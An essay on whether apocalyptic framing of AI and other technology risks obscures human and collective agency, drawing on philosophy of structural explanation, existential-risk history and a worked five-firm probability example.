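# Individual agency and structural explanation in debates about technology risk

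## The claim, the terms and the background

Existential-risk research is the study of dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Its usual subjects are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). One of the most persistent objections to the field is about agency, people's capacity to change what happens by choosing differently. Critics argue that writers who describe a technology as a coming apocalypse make it look like a force of nature, and leave out the people who build it and the collective decisions that could change its course.

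Critics revived the objection in the autumn of 2026. That September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and posted that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10 per cent. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, disputed the framing more than the numbers. He blamed the industry for presenting technical advance as "tantamount to an inevitable law of nature".

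### The claim in its strongest form

The better version of the charge against writers about catastrophe concerns what their readers end up discussing. The weaker version, that these writers deny anyone can do anything, would be refuted by a single sentence of policy advice. A writer can grant in passing that people build the technology and could stop, and still organise the whole account around a machine, a date and an ending. Readers then lose sight of the choices made by the firms that trained the system, the states that chose not to regulate it and the citizens who might have voted on it, because these groups appear, if at all, only as affected by events.

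In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp describe how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities, comes to be treated as inevitable. Somebody first assumes that AGI will exist with some probability. The assumption then becomes a premise that constrains every later policy choice, when AGI ought to be treated as one possible outcome that a society might promote or avoid. Public debate shifts from which AI systems people want, and who should develop them under what limits, to how to align a coming superintelligence with human values. "What agency does this framing give citizens and their governments?" they ask. They direct the question at optimists too, since promises of paradise can crowd out choice just as predictions of doom can. One of their examples is the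 declaration by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that his company knows how to build AGI.

### Four claims that travel together

People who make the objection usually assert several things at once, and evidence for one of them often has no bearing on the rest.

One claim is that writers on catastrophe present outcomes as determined. This is a claim about texts, so anyone can check it by reading them and noting whether the subject of the verbs is the company or "AI", and whether the writer proposes anything that would change the outcome.

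That the outcomes are not determined is a claim about the world, and close reading cannot establish it. It depends on how hard competition pushes the builders and on whether societies have held back dangerous technologies before. If a race between laboratories had made some disaster unavoidable, a fatalistic text about it would be accurate, and a critic could complain only of its effect on morale. The *New York Times* took the hopeful side nine days after Coxon's resignation, in an editorial that argued from the history of nuclear arms control that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. The philosopher Sasha Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, welcomed that as an antidote to "the current AI fatalism" but thought the argument relied too heavily on the words "once it decides to". The editorial did not explain how a society comes to recognise such a danger.

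A third claim is that audiences act less, or act worse, after hearing such warnings. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had left out the essential matter of what anyone should do. This describes the text fairly, but it would take surveys and experiments to show whether the omission makes readers passive, since a frightened reader might also join a campaign. The audiences also include powerful people. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that, even if technology does not drive history, it matters in practice that powerful people think it does.

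The last claim, about power, is that the framing shields those who build the technology. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders' warnings present their work as maximally important and worthy of unprecedented investment, and distract from the damage AI already does. Müller and Spielkamp make a more institutional argument, that a company can look responsible by funding research on distant dangers, which do not threaten its business model, while avoiding accountability for nearer ones.

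Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls the stories about corporate motives clearly false. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. He adds that the company leaders now giving these warnings were already giving them before they had companies. His evidence concerns the motives behind the warnings, which don't determine whether the warnings are true or whether they benefit the firms whose staff give them. The claim about power therefore needs separate evidence on who gains from the framing.

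### The opposite complaint

Other writers on technology risk have worried that the debate focuses too much on individual decision-makers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts had come to divide AI dangers into misuse by unethical people and accidents in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus attention on the last step in the causal chain, the bad actor or the rogue machine. The usual remedies are therefore ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment of culprits.

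They illustrate what this leaves out with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had deliberately switched the brake off. An oversensitive brake would have made the car look bad beside its competitors, and the engineers felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

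The test behind the example is how much the danger would fall if one person or organisation behaved differently. If it would fall sharply, the misuse and accident perspectives direct attention to the right place. If it would stay roughly the same, Zwetsloot and Dafoe advise looking at the situation that all the actors share, much as someone studying avalanches may learn more from how the slope became so steep than from what triggered a slide.

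Critics of apocalyptic framing think it leaves out too many of the people making choices, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe think discussions of risk focus too narrowly on individuals. These complaints are less opposed than they sound, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe think dangers with structural causes call for norms and institutions that change many people's behaviour together, and the critics accuse doom-laden writers of hiding collective decisions of that sort.

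### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The definition covers a war that left a few thousand people with no way to rebuild civilisation, but not a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity and left the survivors able to rebuild. Apocalyptic framing means presenting a technology mainly in terms of a coming, all-encompassing and final catastrophe. For example, a journalist might cover a new AI model by describing human extinction and never mention the company's decision to release the model.

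Individual agency is the capacity of one person or organisation to change an outcome by choosing differently. A driver exercises it by braking in time for a pedestrian. Collective agency is the capacity of many actors to change an outcome by acting together, even where none could do so alone. No single country could have protected the ozone layer, but the parties to the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, could do so by jointly cutting ozone-destroying chemicals.

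Structure means the incentives, rules, relations and material systems that constrain actors' choices. A structural explanation attributes an outcome to those constraints rather than to anyone's particular motives or decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the First World War as an example. On one prominent but still contested reading, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped turn a crisis among largely defensive states into a general war. Because the trains ran as intended, the case also illustrates structural risk, which arises from how a technology and its competitive environment shape each other, even without misuse or malfunction.

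Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will come whatever anyone does. A fatalist leaves their seat belt undone because they believe the day of their death is already fixed. Technological determinism, by contrast, is the belief that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society. It has hard and soft forms. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner reduced the strongest version to two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting every pattern of social life, and that technological change is the most important single source of social change. The standard example is Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist.

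Soft determinism holds that technology and society influence each other. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner borrowed the phrase from William James. He supported the idea with the example of Japan, which had women office workers but hardly any typewriters, although engineers liked to say that the typewriter had brought women into offices. He thought machines still shaped the organisation of work, but that engineers designed them around the wages and schooling of the available workers.

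A determinist of either kind need not be a fatalist. A determinist can hold that mill owners were bound to decide to buy steam engines, and that they would not have bought them without making that decision. A fatalist holds that their decision made no difference.

### Prophecy and conditional warning

An unconditional prophecy describes a future that no choice can alter, while a conditional warning names or implies a choice on which the future depends. Both can frighten a reader equally, but only the prophecy leaves the reader nothing to do. The title of Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts an outcome as absolute as any prophecy's, but makes it conditional on someone building "it". Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

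Critics and defenders of such writing often disagree about whether it is deterministic. Müller and Spielkamp cite an earlier essay by Yudkowsky as an example of pessimistic determinism, though its headline was a demand to shut down AI development. A defender would point to that demand. A critic could answer that a condition the writer thinks nobody will meet ("unless every great power stops next year") affects readers much as a prophecy would.

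Probabilities blur the line further. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90 per cent chance that companies will build a certain system, a 30 per cent chance that it kills everyone if they do, and no chance of that if they don't. The overall forecast is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 per cent. That figure would fall to zero if the companies decided not to build the system, but quoted alone it sounds like a property of the technology, like the failure rate of a bridge. As Ball reports it, Hubinger's "greater than 10 per cent" comes with no statement of what people will do in the meantime.

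### Where the argument came from

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) treats human extinction as a recent idea, although stories about the end of the world are ancient. In religious accounts of the apocalypse, humanity always survived, whether on Earth, in an afterlife or through a cycle of rebirth. Extinction in the modern sense is total, irreversible and caused by natural laws, and scientists agreed on almost no mechanism that could cause it until the second half of the twentieth century.

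Nuclear weapons changed that. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 and added its Doomsday Clock two years later to warn the public about "dangerous technologies of our own making". The clock's keepers set it at two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the first thermonuclear tests, at seventeen minutes in 1991, when the Cold War ended, and at a hundred seconds in 2020. Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and their co-signatories wrote in 1955 that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race", a claim that was both conditional and hedged. The philosopher Günther Anders argued that people could now produce more than they could imagine, and might know that a chain of events could kill everyone without the possibility ever becoming morally real to them. Mudd applies this "Promethean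 gap" to AI.

Meanwhile, historians and political theorists were arguing about whether anyone steers technology. Heilbroner thought that productive technology follows a roughly fixed sequence. As evidence, he noted that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time, that advances come in small steps, and that scientists can predict in general terms what lies decades ahead. He explained the sequence by arguing that an age can build only what its knowledge and manufacturing skill allow. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, lacked the manufacturing skill to fit a piston to its cylinder easily.

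But he also thought that societies influence how technology develops. Manufacture with interchangeable parts failed to catch on in France and England because it lacked government interest or a market, but it succeeded in the United States with government support. He concluded that technological determinism was the problem of one historical period, in which technical change had been unleashed while "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". He thought it would remain relevant until the public had far more control over technology.

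Winner found a feeling among physicists, economists and poets that technology had escaped human direction, and asked what truth there was in it. He knew that it had been used as an excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, had told the Nuremberg court that nothing could stop "unleashed technology and science" from destroying humanity. Winner rejected the excuse but found it telling that so many people had accepted it. He also quoted an early version of the critics' claim from Seymour Melman, a scholar of the arms industry. Melman thought that theories of man as the prisoner of his weapons were self-defeating because they drew attention away from the officials who made the decisions: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." Winner granted that such criticism made a great deal of sense, but continued his inquiry because he thought more obvious ways of talking about politics missed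 something. He diagnosed "somnambulism (rather than determinism)", meaning that societies let new technologies set the conditions of life, piece by piece, without noticing that they could have argued about those conditions.

*Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith 1994) reopened the question with thirteen essays and a reprint of Heilbroner's article. Allan Dafoe later proposed a version of technological determinism based on economic and military competition.

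The study of existential risk became a separate field after 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper that defined the term and classified the ways in which humanity might perish or fall permanently short of its potential. Bostrom also proposed a rule that decisions should maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster. Beard and Torres divide what followed into three overlapping waves. The first grew from transhumanism, the hope that technology will take people beyond their present biology. The second came with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with given resources and is concerned with the far future. Researchers in the third drew on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, and gave more attention to global systems than to ethics.

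Criticism grew with the field, and some of it came from inside. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, for example, called the field's dominant strand the "techno-utopian approach". Müller and Spielkamp later connected the two histories by putting technological determinism first in their list of the philosophical weaknesses of AGI and longtermist thinking.

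## What a structural explanation says about choice

A structural explanation usually doesn't imply that nobody's decision mattered, though it can sound that way. Philosophers of social science have worked out how much it does rule out by using examples much smaller than an arms race, and a favourite is about exam grades.

### The curve and the ball

In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), Alan Garfinkel imagined a teacher who decides beforehand that a class will get one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A because her paper is the best. Garfinkel thought the obvious explanation, that she wrote an original and thoughtful paper, was inadequate, since in that class such a paper earns an A only if nobody else writes a better one.

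Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, uses the case to show how a rule changes what needs explaining. A teacher who marked fifty papers on their merits could assign three grades in 3^50 ways, about 7 × 10^23. The curve allows roughly one in 227 million of those. Explaining Mary's grade means picking out the actual result from that much smaller set, which requires comparing her with her classmates.

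Mary's hard work won her the A that would otherwise have gone to the student who came second, but it didn't change the number of As. Even if all fifty students had worked twice as hard, there would still have been only one A under the same rule. But the students could have together asked the teacher for a different rule, and the teacher could have changed it quickly.

Haslanger's example is a dog treat that she stuffs into a ball. She throws the ball, it rolls down a hill, and the treat ends up in a gully. Somebody could explain this by tracing the treat's path through the air and down the slope, about an inch above the ground. It is much easier to say that the treat was in the ball and the ball rolled into the gully.

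Haslanger thinks the easier explanation is also the better one. It is more stable, because it would still hold if she had thrown the ball higher or put a spin on it, or if the wind had been stronger. It is also a better guide to intervention, because it shows that someone could keep the treat out of the gully by catching the ball or throwing it somewhere else. And it leads us to ask why the treat was in a ball at all, which tracing the treat's path would not do.

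The parts of a structure constrain each other, so a structural explanation doesn't work for a mere collection, such as a handful of loose treats. By that standard, five companies that sell AI models form a structure only when each company's options depend on what the other four are doing.

### What sets an event off and what shapes it

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes, which people often confuse. In one example, Clyde stands up when the Queen enters the room. Her entrance is the triggering cause, which explains why he stood at that moment. The structuring cause is that he is her subject and etiquette requires subjects to stand, which explains why he stood rather than clapped or stayed in his seat. Haslanger concludes that the two need not compete, because they explain different things.

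Some disputes about AI are between compatible explanations. Suppose a company releases a model before finishing its safety tests. "The chief executive approved it" explains why that model came out that week, and "its rivals were about to release theirs" may explain why companies keep cutting tests short. A writer who gives only the second explanation leaves out a decision, as the critics of apocalyptic framing complain, but says nothing false about it.

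Jackson and Pettit (1992), in *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism*, disputed the assumption that, other things being equal, a more detailed explanation is always better. Their standard example is a sealed flask of water that cracks when someone heats it to boiling point. Particular molecules broke the glass, and in principle a physicist could list them, but if those molecules had been elsewhere, others would have broken it. Jackson and Pettit say that the boiling water "programs for" the crack. They define a program explanation as one that identifies a condition which ensures that there will be causes to produce the event, "if not the actual causes, then some others" (quoted in *Atomism versus holism in social ontology*, 2023). In the same way, a long drought explains a forest fire regardless of who drops the match.

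The model makes motives less informative when it is applied to people. The review article *Social structural explanation* describes American suburbs where strict land-use rules keep house prices high and exclude poorer, mostly non-white buyers. Some residents support the rules because they are racist, and others because they want good schools and stable property values. Both groups vote the same way, so their beliefs can't be inferred from their votes. Changing the racists' minds might have little effect while the incentives remain.

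If competition between AI companies is tight enough, the long-running argument about whether their leaders are sincere has no bearing on what the companies release. A frightened executive and a cynical one would release the same model in the same month. Whether competition is that tight is a factual question, and calling the situation structural does not answer it.

Jackson and Pettit did not think their model ruled out free choice. They accepted both the individualist's claim that people are autonomous agents and the collectivist's claim that individuals often make little difference to the course of history, and these claims are compatible.

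### How a choice can fail to matter

Structure can take away a person's options, or it can leave them in place but make the result not depend on which one the person picks. The philosophical literature is mostly about the first case and debates about technology risk are mostly about the second, and much confusion comes from conflating them.

Jason, a character from another of Haslanger's papers, is poor and depends on the first bus to get to his factory shift at six in the morning. The city cuts the route, his manager has no other shift to offer, and he loses his job. Ross (2023), in *What is social structural explanation?*, calls this an extreme constraint, because Jason could not have got to work on time whatever he decided. A strong constraint leaves several options open but makes one much easier or more rational than the rest. For example, someone who lives next door to a burger bar and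 five miles from the nearest fresh vegetables can still choose the vegetables, but burgers are much easier to get.

Haslanger's main case, a couple called Lisa and Larry, falls in between. They are equally talented and free of prejudice about gender roles. They have a baby, cannot afford childcare, and live where women earn on average 75 per cent of what men earn. One of them has to stay home, and Lisa freely and reasonably decides to do so. When many couples make the same decision, employers come to expect women to leave, and the pay gap that led to the decision persists. Haslanger holds that a structure sets "the possibility space for agency", meaning the range of things a person in a given position can realistically do.

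Ross agrees with Haslanger about constraint but rejects her further idea that structures explain the way wholes explain their parts. Jason is also part of a family, a church and the population of the Earth, but none of those explains why he lost his job. Ross prefers to treat structure and individual agency as two interacting causes, like the switch and the battery in a torch. The switch controls the light only when the battery is in, and the battery controls it only when the switch is on. On this view, a cause is anything that would change the outcome if somebody changed it, so the bus route is a cause of the sacking in the ordinary sense.

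Structure then differs from an ordinary cause in that it limits which outcomes are possible and channels what people do without triggering it. People tend to think of it as external to the process. They also treat it as fixed, partly because public policy usually takes longer to change than a person's mind. Ross adds that people do cause social structures, but earlier in the causal chain and over a longer period than the one under study. That seems the most useful point for the dispute about apocalyptic framing, because a writer who takes competition between AI companies as given may be right for the next three months but not for the next ten years.

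Jason's problem was that he had no options, but an AI company that could stop tomorrow, at a loss its owners could bear, does have an option. The company's problem, if it has one, is that stopping might not change what happens to everyone else.

### Which structure?

"Structure" can mean anything from one professor's marking scheme to industrial capitalism. In *The Structures of Social Structural Explanation*, Sterken (2018) accepts that structural explanations are often better than individual ones, but argues that Haslanger turns to large structures too quickly. Sterken thinks "broad and deep" structures, such as the gendered division of labour, explain a case like Lisa's less well than "local and flexible" ones, such as what her employer pays and the lack of a nursery nearby.

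Sterken's best argument is that if a deep structure explains why Lisa quit, we have to say she would have quit even with a better job. This is because a deep structure is by definition one that would have been much the same in any slightly different world. But Lisa surely wouldn't have quit a job that paid enough to cover childcare. Explaining her choice by a deep structure also points to remedies that are hard to carry out and might never reach her.

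The objection seems right about Lisa but weaker about the pattern. Someone who asks why so many more women than men give up their jobs needs to know what these women's situations have in common, and a list of bad employers won't show that. As a compromise, *Social structural explanation* suggests treating broad structures as generalisations about many local ones. It also raises a problem with explanations that cite broad structures. Nobody can vary "capitalism" while holding everything else constant, so it is hard to say what a claim like "capitalism causes this" predicts.

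The claim that "capitalism is driving the AI race" has the same problem. It may be true, but it doesn't predict whether the race would slow if companies were liable for the damage their models did, or if two chief executives trusted each other. A narrower explanation can make predictions about such things that could turn out to be wrong.

The philosopher Robin Zheng, whose view the same review describes, argues that we pick out as causes the factors we are willing and prepared to change, and treat the rest as background. After a hurricane, most people blame the storm, although weak sea walls were just as necessary to the disaster. On this view, writers who name "the race" and critics who name the companies disagree partly about what they would like to change, though their preferences don't alter the causal facts. Robert Nozick joked about "normative sociology", the study of what the causes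 of problems ought to be, and people who always blame an institution they already disliked may be doing the same.

### If one actor behaved differently

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is whether the danger would stay about the same if one agent behaved differently. The test is about results, so it applies even to agents with plenty of options. Analysts usually divide AI dangers into misuse and accidents, and in both cases they assume that the danger would fall. For misuse, they imagine a malicious person with different motives or no access to the technology, and for accidents, a more patient or competent engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that in many situations neither change would help much.

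On their account of the Uber case, the emergency brake that the engineers had switched off would have prevented the crash, so one team's choice was decisive for that death. The test supports a claim about a type of event rather than about that particular crash. A unit that feared closure and had to impress people with smooth rides would have gone on trading safety for appearances, whoever its engineers were.

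The possible closure of their unit was structural for the engineers, who could not change it, but the new chief executive could decide whether it happened. He or she might have removed much of the pressure by promising that the unit's survival did not depend on a smooth ride, though pressure from the market would have remained. It is therefore worth asking for whom a danger is structural before accepting that explanation.

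If the contested reading of the railways in 1914 is right, they illustrate Ross's point about time. On that reading, ministers could not redraw a continent's timetables in the middle of a crisis, but people had drawn up those timetables and could have replaced them over several years.

Technology changed the situation that decision-makers faced in the railway case, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe worry that AI could do the same in nuclear deterrence. Deterrence depends on each state's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back. If AI made hidden submarines and missile launchers easier to track, a government with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI systems.

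Situations also shape technology, as at Uber. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and the slower side turned out to be at a disadvantage. He described a choice that depends on what adversaries do. More recently, analysts have applied similar ideas to the software itself. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, includes a category for dangers that come from the incentives of interacting AI systems or from how they are connected, such as failures that cascade from one system to the next.

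Whether a disaster is called "accidental" or "structural" affects who gets the blame. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable when it was an obvious risk that people had not taken seriously enough. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that the opposite was true for products. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests that no one person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives push them towards less caution. Both seem right about how the words sound, but neither word settles who was at fault. The excuse that someone else would have done it needs a moral argument as well as a causal one.

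### Five firms

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how one choice can matter little and a joint choice a great deal. Suppose five firms each have an independent 50 per cent chance of building some dangerous system. The chance that all five refrain is 0.5^5, or about 3.1 per cent, so the chance that at least one builds it is about 96.9 per cent.

| What the firms do | Chance that at least one builds the system |
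|---|---|
| All five have a 50% chance | 96.9% |
| One withdraws, four stay at 50% | 93.8% |
| One cuts its chance to 10%, four stay at 50% | 94.4% |
| All five cut their chance to 10% under an agreement | 41.0% |
| One leaves the agreement and returns to 50% | 67.2% |

A firm that withdraws makes a difference only if it would have built the system and the other four would all have refrained. The other four all refrain one time in sixteen, so a complete withdrawal lowers the risk by only about three percentage points. This is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural case, in which one agent changes its behaviour as much as it can and the risk stays roughly the same.

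An agreement that cuts every firm's chance to 10 per cent lowers the danger by 56 points. One firm that makes the same cut alone lowers it by 2.5 points, so five such cuts would lower it by only 12.5 points if their effects simply added up. The agreement achieves more because each firm's restraint lowers the danger more when the others are restrained too.

The last row shows that once the agreement holds, a single firm that goes back to its old ways raises the danger by 26 points. Before the agreement, the same firm's choice between the same two courses changed the danger by 2.5 points. In this case, collective agency has given each firm much more individual agency, including the power to do harm.

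The assumption most likely to mislead is independence, which means that the other firms carry on unchanged when one leaves. An exit might embarrass them, or reassure them that they can slow down. If it lowered each remaining firm's chance to 40 per cent, the danger would fall to 87 per cent, a much larger reduction than if they had carried on unchanged. But the others might hire the departing firm's staff and go after its customers. If that raised each firm's chance to 60 per cent, the danger would be 97.4 per cent, slightly higher than before the exit. Nobody can tell whether a conscientious exit does good without knowing how rivals respond.

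The firms' chances of success might also be linked. Suppose the system works only if one scientific idea turns out to be right, and that every firm will build it in that case. The chance that someone builds it is then 50 per cent whether there are five firms or four, so one firm's exit does not reduce it. The calculation also ignores timing, although a two-year delay might matter a great deal, and it treats one dangerous system as being as bad as five. It also assumes the 50 per cent without explaining it. Race models are an attempt to explain that figure by making each competitor's caution depend on the others'.

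Even so, the example shows that "no single firm could have prevented this" does not imply that the firms together could not have prevented it. The premise is about changing one firm's behavior while the others stay the same, but the conclusion is about changing the behavior of all of them. The same mistake is easy to make about scenarios of gradual disempowerment, where people hand over influence to AI in many small steps and no single step is decisive.

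A structural explanation can deny that one actor's choice matters much without denying that joint choice does. A fatalist denies both, and so must believe that the 96.9 per cent would not change even if all five firms signed the agreement and kept to it. Hardly anyone who talks about arms races seems to believe that, but many of them believe that the firms, or the states behind them, will never sign. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say a working agreement would need a shared definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw the lines, technical means of monitoring them, and enough political will to punish cheats. They also point out that governments made such an agreement work, at least for a while, with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Someone who doubts that this can happen in time may be very pessimistic, but they are forecasting what people will choose, and evidence about past agreements and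 present incentives could change their mind.

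## How critics read the literature on existential risk

Critics say that writers on catastrophe hide people's choices, a claim that readers can check against the texts. The critics have quoted many sentences that leave out the people involved, but they have paid less attention to nearby sentences, which sometimes mention those people.

The most detailed version of the charge came from inside the field. Cremer and Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021) while working at two of its main research centres, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and republished it as a book chapter in 2024. They criticise how the field analyses risk, but some of the problem starts with the grammar of the field's writing.

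### Sentences without people

The simplest way to leave human agents out of a sentence is to make a technology its subject. In *The Problem* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote of artificial superintelligence that "ASI will be able to destroy us", without mentioning the people who train, sell or license it. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which many researchers and company leaders signed, is a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It doesn't identify who is creating the risk or who ought to reduce it.

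Abstract nouns work in a similar way. In the AlgorithmWatch position paper, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp illustrate technological determinism with a passage by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote that business could go on as usual only if "current trends" were to "effectively grind to a halt". The trends MacAskill and Moorhouse list include larger training runs. Companies decide to pay for these runs, but calling them a trend makes them seem to continue by themselves until something stops them.

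The passive voice can also obscure who acted. Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2023 that "the starting gun has been fired on a globally competitive race", without saying who had fired it. He went on to mention companies and countries, but only as competitors who would all push as far and as fast as they could.

The words "we" and "humanity" obscure who is acting because they include everyone. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord described what would follow "if we steer humanity to a place of safety", and Cremer and Kemp asked who "we" were. Humanity includes both a fisherman in Kiribati and the head of a chip company, but only the company head has any real influence over its direction.

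Grammar alone proves little, though. "The dam burst" is true even if the engineers used cheap concrete, and a superintelligent system is the right subject for a sentence about what it would do after somebody built it. A fairer test is whether the text mentions the builders elsewhere, and MIRI's document does. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) calls the document fatalistic, but also quotes its remark that "the leading AI companies are explicitly trying to achieve goal-oriented behavior" and its criticism that laboratories and researchers are not taking the problem seriously.

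*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A "black ball" is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. Each ball's colour is fixed before it is drawn, whereas much of the danger of real weapons comes from later decisions about how many to make, who may hold them and how quickly to launch them. Politics does matter in Bostrom's account, since a black ball is fatal only to a civilisation with weak policing and weak global governance. But he treats politics mainly as a possible remedy for the danger, and hardly at all as a source of it.

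Some writers allow for only two outcomes, salvation and extinction. In 2002, Bostrom wrote that "we should not blame civilization or technology for imposing big existential risks" because, as he had defined existential risk, failing to develop a technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster. Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition puts a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technical progress in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone.

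Finally, a writer can address only the few people with the power to act. In a 2021 magazine essay, Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe began one piece of advice with "If you find yourself in a position to influence the macroparameters of preventive policing". Hardly any magazine readers are in that position, and the rest learn that other people will make the decisive choices.

### From hazards to inventions

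Cremer and Kemp criticize the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, counting everyone who will ever live. Strong longtermists think that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever is best for the far future. Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an ideal type, a simplified model that real texts match to varying degrees, and accept that few publications contain all of it.

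Cremer and Kemp's argument about agency starts from how the field measures danger. The field's best-known books list hazards, usually engineered pandemics, AGI, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids, and ask whether each could kill everyone or ruin humanity's prospects. Cremer and Kemp say this equates risk with hazard. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, breaks risk into four parts. Hazard is the thing that could do harm, exposure is how far people and property are in its way, vulnerability is how badly they would suffer if it reached them, and response covers the danger people add by reacting to it.

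The difference changes what counts as a serious threat. Ord considers supervolcanoes, which are rare and enormous. Cremer and Kemp note that a much smaller eruption could also cause a catastrophe if it struck infrastructure that much of the world depends on. They make a similar point about spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The spraying might do little direct harm, but if a war or a solar flare stopped it for long enough, the warming it had been preventing would arrive all at once.

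The four-part version also covers more people's decisions. Take an AI system that can find flaws in the software that runs power stations. The company that trained it created the hazard. An electricity firm adds exposure when it connects its controls to the internet, and regulators leave the grid vulnerable if they don't require a manual backup. A government that panics and shuts down the whole network may cause a longer blackout than any attacker would have. An analyst who looked only at the hazard would see at most the company's decision to train the system.

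Defenders of the hazard lists can reply that if a superintelligent system could get around any backup, reducing exposure and vulnerability would achieve little, and whether to build the system would be almost the only decision that mattered. This reply applies only to that case, and it depends on a strong view of what superintelligence could do. It also makes the builders' decision more important, so it doesn't justify leaving them out.

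The second step in the argument is that the field rarely asks what drives the hazards. Cremer and Kemp think its writers often assume that dangers "naturally and apolitically arise" from technological progress, which nobody directs. On that assumption, there is little reason to study who funds a technology and what they expect to gain, and limiting people's exposure to it seems pointless because it will arrive anyway.

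Cremer and Kemp find several reasons why the literature doesn't treat stopping a technology as an option. Bostrom proposed that all important basic capabilities will eventually be obtained if development doesn't cease, and others argue that military and economic competition forces states to build whatever gives them an advantage. Some effective altruists think a ban is possible but that campaigning for one would be a poor use of effort. Cremer and Kemp reply that all of these reasons lead people to leave a ban out of the options they consider.

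Someone who thinks a ban is possible but a bad bet may make the same recommendations as someone who thinks technological progress will continue whatever people decide. But the first person accepts that people could choose a ban, and a successful treaty might change their mind, while the second would see the same treaty as a delay. Cremer and Kemp infer determinism largely from what the texts recommend, and they are open about this, with phrases such as "often appears to assume", but recommendations are weak evidence of which belief a writer holds.

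Cremer and Kemp's best example is Ord's treatment of AI. Ord rates AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next hundred years and acknowledges that slowing or halting its development could reduce the risk. His policy recommendations support research into AGI that shares human goals, but Cremer and Kemp find no matching call for moratoria, transparency rules or surveys of what citizens want. His book doesn't deny that people could stop developing AI, but it offers hardly any ways to bring that about.

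### Changing the order of inventions

The field proposes differential technological development instead of bans. This means speeding up some technologies and slowing down others so that they arrive in the safest order, with protective inventions coming before the dangers they protect against.

A made-up example shows how this could help. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in fifteen, and that each undefended year carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster. The risk over the five-year gap is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6 per cent. If funders bring the defence forward by three years and regulators delay the dangerous technology by one, the gap shrinks to one year and the risk to 2 per cent. These choices would remove most of the risk even though both technologies still arrive.

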